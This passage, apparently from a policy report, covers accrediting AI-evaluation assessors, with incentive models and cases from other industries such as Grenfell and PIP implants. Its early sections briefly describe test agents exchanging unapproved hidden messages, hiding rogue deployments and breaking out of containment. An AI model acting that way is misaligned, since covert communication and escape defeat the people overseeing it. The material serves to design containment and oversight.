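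METR also concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was looking for one. An accreditor reading the report in May would have had no reason to suspend anyone, but it could have asked assessors how they isolate groups of agents, a question the July attack would then have made urgent.

Within ten days of learning of the attack, the accreditor writes *interim criteria*, which are temporary rules that apply until a proper standard exists. For tests with several agents, an assessor might have to:

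- list every route by which the agents could exchange messages, including shared files;
- check from outside that the test machines cannot reach the internet, or record which sites they may reach;
- name a person who watches the test and can stop it;
- store the logs where the agents cannot alter them.

The accreditor would have to write these rules before anyone fully understood the incident, because the post-mortem by two METR employees and a contractor came out only in late August. The rules should expire after six months unless the accreditor renews them, so that a mistake made in haste doesn't become permanent.

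The accreditor then sends a *notice* to every assessor whose scope includes agents. Each assessor has two weeks to report whether it runs tests with several agents, whether it meets the criteria, and whether its old logs contain signs of unapproved communication. The accreditor also publishes a version for developers and customers that describes the new rules but leaves out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

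*Re-examination* takes about six weeks and begins with the assessors that run the most dangerous tests. Staff inspect each test environment and read a sample of logs. As a small proficiency test, they could also add a harmless hidden message channel to a practice environment and see whether the assessor finds it.

Finally, the accreditor issues a *revised scope*. Suppose an assessor's accreditation covered "the cyber capabilities of AI agents". If the assessor meets the new criteria, the accreditor revises the scope to include testing groups of agents in an isolated network. If the assessor has only tested agents one at a time, the accreditor records that in the scope. If the assessor can't establish whether its agents communicated, the accreditor suspends its accreditation for agent tests but lets it continue with tests in which a model only answers questions. Customers can also see from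 the more exact wording that a test of one agent may reveal little about what a group could do.

The ten-week timetable is plausible because the interim criteria mostly concern containment, which engineers already know how to check. Writing criteria for a prospective risk would be harder. If the only sign of danger were a surprising score on a virology test, specialists might spend months disagreeing about what the score meant. The accreditor could require assessors to report such scores, but would have little basis for telling them how to test for the danger.

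### Accreditation that expires

Under UKAS's four-year cycle or ANAB's five-year one, an accreditation generally stays in force between reviews unless the accreditor acts. A shorter time limit makes the assessor prove its competence again or lose its status. An accreditor could grant accreditation for 12 months for tests of dangerous capabilities and keep the normal cycle for audits of management systems. A fixed expiry date is simple, but it may come long after a test has become useless, or force a costly review when nothing has changed.

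Brundage and colleagues propose *live certification*, in which certificates lapse when their assumptions change. The developer would warn the auditor of planned changes, and automated monitoring would check for others. After a material change, the certificate would carry a warning or be downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. A public website could list each developer's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions, so that customers would notice changes in a certificate's status.

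Other industries use versions of this idea. Companies with information-security certificates must keep their controls working at all times, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. But AI developers may change their products far more often, and a model's behaviour can shift gradually.

The proposal covers certificates that auditors give to developers, but an accreditor could apply the same approach to its own decisions. It might accredit an assessor for biological tests on the assumption that a particular virologist works there, the test is still hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and the containment arrangements are unchanged. If the virologist left, the assessor would have to tell the accreditor and could not start new biological evaluations until it found a replacement.

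### Which changes matter?

Live certification works only if someone can tell important changes from trivial ones. Even a small change, such as giving a model a new tool or slightly loosening a filter, may make the model much easier to misuse without any retraining.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes over five years, and 20 of them affect safety enough to need a review. The table compares two settings of an automated alarm, using invented but plausible detection rates.

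| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Important changes that set it off | 90% | 60% |
| Unimportant changes that set it off | 5% | 1% |
| Reviews over five years | 67 | 22 |
| Reviews that find an important change | 18 | 12 |
| Important changes missed | 2 | 8 |

The sensitive alarm triggers three times as many reviews, and nearly three-quarters of them find nothing important, so reviewers might start to dismiss its warnings. The less sensitive alarm saves work but misses eight important changes, and the certificate stays in force after each of them. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed change could do. An accreditor might accept the less sensitive alarm for a summarisation tool but not for a model that can attack computer networks.

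A practical rule could always require a review when a model is retrained, loses a safeguard or gains access to the internet. After other changes, the assessor would rerun a short set of tests and investigate if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. The EU Code's criteria for when one model is "similarly safe" to another could be a starting point for the list of changes that always require a review.

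Assessors also need a way to find changes that developers do not report. The tool stampr-AI checks from outside whether a model's "fingerprint", its typical pattern of answers, has changed. Brundage and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know the limits of such methods, and have done little work on whether these methods can detect changes to a model's standing instructions or filters.

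### How many people would this take?

An accreditor with these duties would need evaluation scientists to judge whether a test measures what it claims to, biologists and cybersecurity specialists to judge whether the danger is realistic, and trained auditors to examine evidence and conflicts of interest. No accreditor has published a staffing plan for such work. A rough estimate can assume that there are 12 accredited assessors and that the accreditor does the following work for each of them every year.

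| Task | Assumed effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the office and documents | 3 people for 10 days | 30 |
| Two past evaluations checked from the files | 3 people for 10 days each | 60 |
| Proficiency test | Share of design and marking | 20 |
| One extra examination after an incident or new risk | 2 people for 10 days | 20 |
| **Total** | | **130** |

Examining twelve assessors would then take 1,560 person-days a year. If each examiner can spend 180 days a year on this work, the accreditor needs nine examiners. It also needs three people to watch for new risks, three to protect the files, two to handle incident and whistleblower reports, three for legal work and decisions, and three for management, which brings the total staff to 23. With 24 assessors, the total would be about 32. The estimate leaves out admitting new assessors, so it is probably too low for the first few years.

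An accreditor with only 23 people would still need about 12 with scarce skills, to work as examiners and risk watchers. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. If the number was 300, one accreditor would need the equivalent of 4% of them, and five countries with separate accreditors would need 20%. The estimate excludes employees of developers and universities, so the total pool is larger.

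The best-known evaluators are small. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC, and UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. Their funding is growing quickly. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. In October, the British government promised AISI an extra £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million.

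Even well-funded public bodies can't match what developers pay. The Star reports that AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. At that salary, 12 specialists would cost an accreditor £1.74 million a year, an amount a developer might offer one person. AISI's recruitment shows that some experts will accept much less money for work they consider important. They may be less willing to do so to check other people's evaluations, which many researchers may find duller than running their own.

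Government faces other obstacles besides pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures, and security clearance rules that can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. An accreditor outside the civil service could avoid the promotion rules but would still need cleared staff to read classified files.

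### Borrowing experts

An accreditor could keep a small permanent staff and borrow specialists when a new risk appears. The Institute for Law and AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for a similar arrangement for the US government during national-security crises. It says that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and that the people with the most current knowledge mostly work elsewhere. Normal federal hiring takes months, so the government would have to arrange to borrow them before a crisis. An accreditor that has ten days to write interim criteria would also need to make these arrangements in advance.

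The people with the most current knowledge also tend to have conflicts of interest. An expert from another assessor would be judging a competitor and could learn its methods. An expert from a developer might be lenient with an assessor that had rated the developer's models favorably, or might pass a rival developer's secrets to their employer. Many specialists also own shares in AI companies, and those who have left a company that is still private may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

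For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should not directly own shares in the audited company, and that the rest of the team should disclose any they own. Someone who recently left a developer could answer a narrow technical question but not lead the work. An accreditor could divide roles in the same way, with borrowed experts advising on, say, virology while its own staff decide the outcome. This protects the decision only if the staff understand the advice well enough to question it, because otherwise the borrowed expert in effect makes the decision.

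Evaluators can also have financial ties to public bodies. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it free use of their models. But its donors include AISI, and it has a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. If AISI or the AI Office became an accreditor, it would have to judge an organisation that it also pays.

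An accreditor could also recruit university researchers, who have fewer conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, including graduate students, to work part-time on audits. These recruits would need practice with confidential files and large-scale tests. Some would also hope to work for a developer after their studies. Requiring them to wait a year or two before taking such a job would reduce that conflict, but it might also deter the best candidates from working for the accreditor.

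## What reasons does an accreditor have to be strict or lenient?

A developer such as Anthropic pays its certifier, and the certifier pays its accreditor. A hospital that buys software built on Claude may rely on the certificate, as may its patients, but they pay neither body. The certifier therefore has a financial reason to please the developer, and the accreditor, which ought to correct for this, has a financial reason to please the certifier.

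An accreditor is too lenient if it accredits assessors despite serious doubts about their competence or independence, and too strict if it turns away assessors who would do good work. Most of the pressures on an accreditor of AI assessors favour leniency, at least until something goes wrong.

### Pressures towards leniency

Fee income is the most direct pressure on an accreditor to be lenient. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), accreditors should in principle be self-supporting. National accreditors may not operate for profit, but they may invest any surplus in expanding their work, so their jobs and plans still depend on fees. The economics article *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier that cares partly about revenue and partly about public welfare, in a market where buyers can't observe how green a product is. The more the certifier cares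 about revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead buyers. Non-profit status probably reduces an accreditor's concern for revenue without eliminating it.

The pressure is greater if an accreditor has few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that people in other fields often see a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An accreditor that worked only on AI and had six equally sized assessors as clients would get 17% of its fees from each. UKAS is much less exposed because it also accredits medical laboratories and many other kinds of assessor.

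Because accreditors compete, assessors can avoid a strict one. BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by three countries' accreditors. If one of them became much stricter than the others, BSI could leave it and keep issuing accredited certificates. The accreditor's managers can foresee this even if BSI never threatens to leave.

Accreditors also want new markets to grow. They have to pay for criteria, training and outside experts before an AI scheme earns anything, and if they reject most early applicants, the scheme has few customers. In November 2025 European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, published its *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation*. In it, the association asks the EU to make accreditation the only way for would-be notified bodies to demonstrate their competence, and to consider AI explicitly in the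 new rules. Both changes might improve oversight, but they would also bring the association's members more work.

An accreditor of AI assessors also depends on industry experts for advice, since few other people can judge a test for dangerous capabilities. If it offends the main evaluation groups, it may lose these advisers. Its staff may hope to work for an assessor or developer, where the pay is much better, and a harsh report on a possible future employer could hurt their chances.

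An accreditor might resist all these pressures if it expected to suffer for its mistakes. But with severe AI risks, it might not be blamed until many years later, if at all.

### When does leniency pay?

A simple model shows how much rarity and delay matter. Suppose an accreditor has doubts about an assessor and can either keep it as a client or turn it away. From a purely financial point of view, leniency pays when

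*F* > *p* × *L* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *F* is the value of the fees the accreditor keeps, minus the cost of earning them. *p* is the probability that the weak assessor lets a failure through and that people trace it to the accreditor. *L* is what the accreditor then loses in clients, compensation and reputation, *t* is the delay in years before that loss, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the accreditor discounts future losses.

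The table uses invented numbers. In each column the accreditor keeps £200,000 in fees, would lose £5 million if people traced a failure to it, and discounts the future at 10% a year.

| | Fault in an ordinary product | Emerging AI risk | Prospective AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the weak assessor lets a failure through | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that people trace the failure to the accreditor | 40% | 10% | 50% |
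| Both (*p*) | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Delay (*t*) | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Expected loss, discounted | £826,000 | £155,000 | £19,000 |
| Does leniency pay? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss (*L*) needed to deter leniency | £1.2 million | £6.4 million | £52 million |

For the ordinary product, the expected loss is about four times the fees, so the accreditor does better by being strict. For the emerging risk, it does better by being lenient, but only because the blame is delayed. If the blame came immediately, the expected loss would be £250,000 and strictness would be better. For the prospective risk, leniency would be better even without a delay, because the expected loss would be only 1% of £5 million, or £50,000.

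A government could try to restore the deterrent by making the loss larger, but an accreditor worth £5 million can't lose £52 million. Once it has closed, it has nothing more to lose, even if the failure cost the public billions. The managers responsible for the decision may also have left within ten years, leaving their successors to take the blame.

The accreditor can also lose its reputation only once. If it were lenient with 12 assessors of ordinary products, it would keep £2.4 million in fees. Assuming independent failures, there would be a 93% chance that people traced at least one failure to the accreditor, and the expected loss would be about £3.8 million. Strictness would still pay, but the expected loss would be 1.6 times the fees instead of four times. An accreditor that has already been lenient several times therefore has less reason to be strict with the next assessor.

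The model leaves out professional pride, legal duties and evaluation by other accreditors, the last of which can expose poor work before anyone gets hurt. Many accreditors would be strict even if it lost them money, because they consider it their job. But an accreditor is less likely to stay strict if it relies on its staff's conscience alone than if its income also depends on being right.

### What economists' models of certification add

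Economists have mostly studied certifiers that examine products, but much of their reasoning also applies to accreditors, which examine assessors. The economists' results depend heavily on their assumptions about the certifier and its customers.

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that discover a seller's private information and choose how much of it to reveal. They can withhold information but never lie, because they are committed to their disclosure rules. In a class of such markets, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. An accreditation certificate, like the monopolist's disclosure, reveals little. A buyer learns that an assessor passed but not, for example, how many planted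 faults it found in a proficiency test. Competition might push accreditors to publish more.

Lying is the subject of a model by Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, in which producers can bribe a certifier to overstate quality. The bribe need not be cash. It can be other profitable business, as many people suspected when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Strausz makes a strong assumption about buyers: they learn a product's true quality after using it, notice every false certificate, and never trust that certifier again. The certifier stays honest if the largest tempting bribe is no greater than the future profits it would lose:

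bribe ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × expected profit per period

The discount factor δ is how much the certifier values £1 in the next period compared with £1 today. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, inspection costs nothing, and the certifier charges a monopolist's usual price of 0.25. Half of producers then buy certificates, so the certifier expects a profit of 0.125 per period. A producer of worthless goods could sell them for 0.25 without a certificate and for 1 with a false one, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. The certifier then stays honest only if δ is at least 0.86.

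If two certifiers split the same work equally at the same price, each has half as much to lose, and the required δ rises to 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification has the features of a natural monopoly and may need a price above the usual monopoly price. Fees can therefore discourage corruption as well as encourage it. He warns that the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting, could make auditors easier to corrupt by leaving them with less future income to lose.

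In Strausz's model, the prospect of future income helps keep a certifier honest because it can take only one bribe before buyers find out. An accreditor that is lenient about tests for a prospective risk might keep dozens of clients for ten years before anyone found out, if anyone ever did. Even a large future income gives it little reason to be strict if leniency is unlikely to put that income at risk.

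*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how the owner of an idea or product chooses a certifier. A tough certifier is less likely to approve it, but its approval persuades more users. Owners with attractive offerings can therefore choose friendlier certifiers. Consistent with this, *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole) found that better technical standards tended to come from organisations friendlier to the standards' sponsors. Choosing a friendly certifier is therefore not always a sign of poor quality.

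Lerner and Tirole's argument holds only if users know which certifiers are tough. Most customers of AI companies probably don't know whether ANAB is stricter than UKAS, and under the accreditors' mutual recognition arrangement they are supposed to treat the two as equivalent. Mutual recognition saves exporters money, but it also leaves accreditors with little reward for being strict and lets assessors choose a lenient accreditor with little harm to their own reputations.

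### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a bond is to default. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of loans into complicated bonds, and the agencies gave many of these their highest grade, AAA. The agencies began downgrading large numbers of them in 2007.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) reports that Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. It quotes an analyst at one of the main rating agencies, who wrote in April 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

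In this model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency receives a signal that is right more often than not. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, so it can reject an unfavorable one and try another agency. Some investors take this into account, while others take ratings at face value. An agency suffers a fixed loss of reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults.

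Under these assumptions, two competing agencies often serve the market worse than one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but the issuer publishes only the favourable ones. Agencies also inflate ratings more for clients who bring more business, and in a boom, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely. Bolton and colleagues cite empirical studies that fit these predictions. For example, Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

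Accreditors' income depends less on favourable results than rating agencies' income does. ANAB, for example, keeps its application fee whatever it decides. But it collects yearly fees only from assessors it accredits, and an assessor that expects a refusal can apply elsewhere. Laws can also make customers more trusting. Bolton and colleagues observe that fund managers may rely on ratings more readily if regulations restrict them to highly rated investments. An audit under SB 813 will count as relevant evidence in court in California, so a developer there may likewise care more about having the audit than about what the auditor could find.

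In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares rating agencies, which governments had certified, with the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that some people want governments to license for AI. Scholl argues that the agencies acted rationally when they inflated ratings, because refusing would have lost them business immediately, while any penalty was years away and too small to threaten their survival. He expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires while competing on speed and cost.

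Scholl's comparison is persuasive about the incentives, but it doesn't show that IVOs must fail, since their behaviour would depend on how closely they were checked. The problem could still be worse for AI than for bonds. Investors can eventually check the ratings against which bonds defaulted, but nobody could do the same for an AI risk that has not yet materialised.

### One national accreditor or several?

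Each EU member state may have only one national accreditor, which may not compete with the assessors it accredits or with other countries' accreditors. An assessor normally has to apply in its own country. The main reasons given in the EU regulation are that competition could commercialise accreditors, which would be incompatible with their role as the last level of control, and that multiple accreditations would add cost without adding value.

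The United States has no such rule. A testing laboratory can choose between ANAB, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation and other accreditors. If one refuses to cover a new field or takes too long, another can win the business.

European Accreditation warns that competition would lead to "accreditation shopping" and weaken accreditors' decisions. Its members are the monopolies in question, so they have an obvious interest in this conclusion. The European Commission has also objected to unofficial accreditors working alongside the national ones, because the unofficial ones could compete while the national ones could not. *Cross border European accreditation in practice (Position Update)*, from the industry group Orgalime, strongly supports non-competition but reports difficulties with the strict rules on using an accreditor abroad.

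A monopoly's main weakness is that it loses few clients by being slow, which matters a great deal because AI changes so fast. ANAB's head start over UKAS on ISO/IEC 42001 is weak evidence that competition speeds up accreditors, since it is only one comparison. National monopolies can also move early, as the Dutch accreditor did when it accredited DEKRA for biometric AI systems.

The EU rule partly remedies slowness. An assessor may apply in another member state if its national accreditor does not offer accreditation for the activity it needs, or has not passed peer evaluation for it. A French evaluator of AI agents could therefore apply in Germany if France had no suitable scheme, but not merely because the French scheme was slow or poorly designed. A monopoly also leaves nobody else in the country to notice and correct the accreditor's mistakes, though foreign peer evaluators may.

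The rule also allows accreditors to compete outside the EU, so a company that sells certificates globally still has a choice of accreditor. It can collect several accreditations, as BSI has done. The European Parliament (2026) expected a proposal in the third quarter of 2026 to revise the wider set of product rules. European Accreditation wants the revision to keep the ban on competition.

For severe AI risks, preventing assessors from shopping for a lenient accreditor is a better reason to have only one than Strausz's argument about reputation, which works only if people discover dishonesty. If there is only one accreditor, an assessor can't punish it for being strict by switching to another, whether or not the accreditor's failures ever come to light. This advantage is largest when the law requires accreditation, because where accreditation is voluntary, an assessor can respond to a strict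 monopoly by working without it.

### Signs of pressure on AI evaluators

Most evidence of pressure in AI concerns assessors, since accreditors have only begun working in this field. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must watch what they say if they want AI companies to "let us back in". She asked what they were leaving out to protect their access and contracts.

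Her account is second-hand and doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed. But it matches a concern raised by Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluation groups, that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models. Bad publicity could add to this pressure. If the press attacks a company after an honest report of an incident, the company may hide the next one, or its evaluator may soften the conclusions.

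A developer can have power over an evaluator without paying it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet OpenAI had a contractual right, which it apparently didn't use, to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can also offer early access, better tools or more time, and withdraw them without explaining why. Paying evaluators from another source would therefore remove only part of their dependence on developers.

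An accreditor could come under the same pressure. If it needs developers' permission to read confidential files, a developer that dislikes its strictness could delay permission or hire assessors accredited by someone else. The accreditor would then have to please developers as well as the assessors who pay it.

If the law required outside evaluation, developers would find it harder to exclude evaluators, but the work could be superficial. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. An assessor that offers the cheapest acceptable audit would then attract many clients, and an accreditor with a financial interest in a growing market would have little reason to object.

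### How blame can make an accreditor too strict

An accreditor can also be biased toward strictness. Newspapers and legislators may blame it if it accredits a poor assessor and a disaster follows, but if it rejects a good assessor, the public never learns which dangers that assessor would have found. An accreditor that gets most of the blame for failures and little credit for successes has a reason to reject applicants who would probably do good work.

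Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent assessor would bring the public benefits worth 10 and an incompetent one would cause harm worth 30. The public then gains on average from accrediting any applicant with less than a 25% chance of being incompetent. The accreditor, however, receives only 1 unit of credit for a competent assessor and 20 units of blame for an incompetent one, so it would accredit an applicant only if that chance was below about 5%. It would turn away an applicant with a 10% chance of being incompetent, even though accrediting that applicant would benefit the public on average.

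Credit ratings are another cautionary example, because official recognition kept competitors out without preventing inflated ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category for agencies whose ratings it recognised. Seven firms initially held this status, but mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. Bolton and colleagues describe the category as an artificial barrier to entry and cite the economist Lawrence White, who called the barrier absolute.

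Excessive strictness could be especially harmful in AI because there are so few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, partly so that the system does not depend on one organisation or one method. A new group with an unusual method may be the most likely to find a danger that established evaluators have missed, but an accreditor would find that method the hardest to defend after a failure. If accreditors borrow experts from established assessors, those experts may also favour requirements that their employers already meet and newcomers can't afford.

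Strict accreditation can also raise developers' costs. If accreditors insist on elaborate audits, assessors will charge more, and small companies may abandon products that pose little danger. The EU regulation tries to limit this by requiring accreditors to check that assessors avoid imposing unnecessary burdens and consider a company's size and the complexity of its technology.

An accreditor can be too strict and too lenient at the same time. It may demand more paperwork from every applicant, because complete files are easy to defend in an inquiry, but avoid setting a hard proficiency test that its largest clients might fail. It may also respond mainly to the latest scandal. After the incidents of 2026, an accreditor has good reason to fear blame if an assessor's test agents break into a real company, so it might reject a promising newcomer over a small gap in its containment rules. But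 it could readily accept a weak test for biological weapons, because no disaster has yet led anyone to ask who approved the tester.

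## How have accreditors performed in other industries?

Outsiders rarely examine an accreditor's work closely, and usually only after something has gone wrong. Five cases are documented well enough to be useful: the British accreditor UKAS, the authorities that oversee Europe's medical-device assessors, the US agency that oversees hospital inspections, a United Nations board for carbon projects, and the US aviation regulator. Only UKAS and the UN board formally accredit assessors, but the others do much the same job by deciding who may assess and checking the assessors' work.

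### UKAS and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The flames spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a plastic core. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, has a chapter on UKAS because UKAS had accredited two of the organisations involved.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified the Reynobond panels made by Arconic. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran large fire tests under the British standard BS 8414, in which a section of external wall burns under controlled conditions. Some of the walls contained combustible insulation, either Kingspan's K15 or Celotex's RS5000.

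UKAS did not keep to its own timetable. Its policy was to assess each of the BBA's 13 product categories, and to watch a BS 8414 test, at least once every four years. Between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the walls and cladding category once, in 2009. It planned to watch a fire test every year from 2011 to 2016 but watched only one, in 2016. There it found that BRE had no formal written procedure for the test and that the test area was disorganised, which suggests that earlier visits would have been useful.

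When UKAS did assess the BBA, it looked mainly at general paperwork. BBA staff certified a new product by following the steps behind an earlier certificate in the same category, and the only record of those steps was the BBA's contract with the manufacturer. The 2006 contract for Reynobond listed topics such as "behaviour under fire" without describing what anyone should do about them. UKAS therefore couldn't tell what the BBA's project manager should have done, or whether they had done it properly. If AI accreditors rely on procedure, as some people recommend, they will need procedures detailed enough to check.

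UKAS also depended on the two organisations to report their own failures. In 2014 the BBA learned that its certificate for K15 contained a very serious misstatement about fire performance. It didn't tell UKAS or record the error where UKAS might have found it. UKAS criticised BRE's internal audits in 2012 and threatened not to renew its accreditation. BRE improved for a while, but UKAS found more problems with the audits in 2014 and 2015. UKAS never made BRE find out why the problems kept recurring.

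Meanwhile, both organisations were accommodating their customers. The Inquiry found that the manager of BRE's test hall advised Celotex on how to improve its wall after a failed test. He also knew that the wall in the second test contained fire-resistant boards that the test report left out. BRE had given him no training in impartiality, and its staff in the hall had no training in reading the drawings they were meant to check each wall against. The BBA let Kingspan supply wording for the K15 certificates and didn't check that it was accurate. An accreditor might not have caught the hidden boards, but it could have discovered the lack of training by asking a few people what they did.

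UKAS was still lenient after the fire. It visited the BBA in July and August 2017 to review the Reynobond certificate's history back to 2008, and made almost no significant criticisms. The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012, which UKAS allowed because its policy required a gap of only two years. His team reported that suitable test data supported the certificate. It failed to notice that Arconic's fire results covered riveted panels but not panels folded into "cassettes", which builders also used. The file also contained letters in which Arconic negotiated the certificate's wording with the BBA, but UKAS did not question this.

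In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several of its BS 8414 reports because the material tested did not represent what it sold. The construction press reported this within weeks, but UKAS did not notice until March 2021. It then sent its fire-testing specialist to BRE. He found weak records and internal audits, but no evidence that BRE had done the tests incorrectly. BRE objected to his report. UKAS replaced it with a milder version without consulting him, and eventually withdrew that too. A few months later, the same specialist carried out BRE's next routine assessment and made numerous adverse findings.

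The Inquiry attributes the BBA's failures to the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. Its main criticism of UKAS is that UKAS "left a great deal to trust" and should have been more sceptical. It doesn't claim that UKAS was lenient to protect its fees. UKAS also seems to have paid little attention to fire, since its advisory committee on construction did not discuss fire testing after 2000. The case is therefore evidence of weak capability and poor discipline, and financial pressure is a possible but unproven cause.

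It also weakens the argument for a single national accreditor. BRE and the BBA had no other official British accreditor to move to, yet UKAS was still too lenient. However, accreditation was voluntary, so a certifier that disliked UKAS's demands could have worked without it. UKAS's only sanctions were to suspend or withdraw accreditation, and it believed confidentiality prevented it from publishing its reasons.

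### What changed after Grenfell

UKAS accepted during the Inquiry that its systems needed improvement. It has changed its contracts so that confidentiality does not prevent it from disclosing fraud or a danger to health or safety. In response to the final report, UKAS said it had already acted on lessons from the fire and would continue to do so.

The Inquiry called voluntary accreditation without powers of enforcement "thoroughly unsatisfactory". It recommended that a new construction regulator assess products and issue certificates itself. Each certificate would include all the test results that supported it, and manufacturers would have to give the regulator each product's full testing history.

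The UK government accepted these recommendations only "in principle", according to *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026), an annual report by the housing ministry (MHCLG). It has refused to let the regulator test or certify products. Its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) explains that this would create a new conflict of interest, presumably because the regulator would have to police its own certificates.

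MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) sets out the ministry's alternative. Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime* reports that every British organisation that tests or certifies construction products would need a licence from the regulator. The government would also build public test facilities, which could check products independently of private laboratories. However, the ministry expects to introduce the main legislation between 2027 and 2029, at least ten years after the fire.

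A licence would remove one of UKAS's main weaknesses, the option of working without official approval. It wouldn't by itself lead to more fire tests being watched, so the regulator will need enough specialists to do the observation that UKAS planned but mostly failed to do. The government still relies on UKAS elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons' *Building Safety Update February 2025* (2025) notes that UKAS-accredited certifiers will verify the competence of fire risk assessors for buildings.

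### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), it visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. The woman who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The court held that EU law did not generally require notified bodies to make such checks, although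 they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the rules.

German authorities were responsible for designating and monitoring TÜV Rheinland, the notified body. The clearest weakness was the standard that officials had to apply, which required so little that even a conscientious official might have found little wrong with TÜV Rheinland's visits. The manufacturer also paid TÜV Rheinland, which could have lost a customer by inspecting more thoroughly.

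From 2013 the EU tightened its checks on manufacturers and on notified bodies. The European Commission told notified bodies to visit factories unannounced at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help the national authority examine a notified body. Other member states could therefore see how a weak notified body worked, even if its own country let it keep operating.

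The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 a few years later. Some lost their designation or had to accept a narrower scope, while others stopped doing the work or merged. The fall shows that the reforms had an effect, but it doesn't measure how many of the departing bodies were incompetent, since good small assessors may also have found the new demands too expensive.

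A new regulation in 2017 then required every remaining body to apply for designation again. The first succeeded only in January 2019, and about 20 had done so by the time the main rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and received 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. In 2023, the EU extended the deadlines to as late as the end of 2028 because it feared that hospitals would run out of useful devices.

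The reform therefore replaced a system that was too lenient with one that had too little capacity. A stricter standard takes assessors longer to apply, and re-examining all assessors at once removes many of them when demand is highest. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators in the world, so an accreditor that made them all requalify at once could stop most outside testing for months.

### Checking the inspectors of American hospitals

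To receive payment from Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, a US hospital must meet federal safety conditions. It can choose inspection by a state agency or by a private organisation, most often the Joint Commission. Americans call these private organisations accreditors, although they inspect hospitals directly. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), one level above them, decides whether to rely on their inspections.

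CMS has a check that UKAS lacked. State inspectors visit a sample of hospitals within about 60 days of a private inspection and look for serious failures to meet the federal conditions. CMS then compares the two sets of findings and considers whether each problem was probably there during the first visit. An AI accreditor could require repeated evaluations that work in much the same way.

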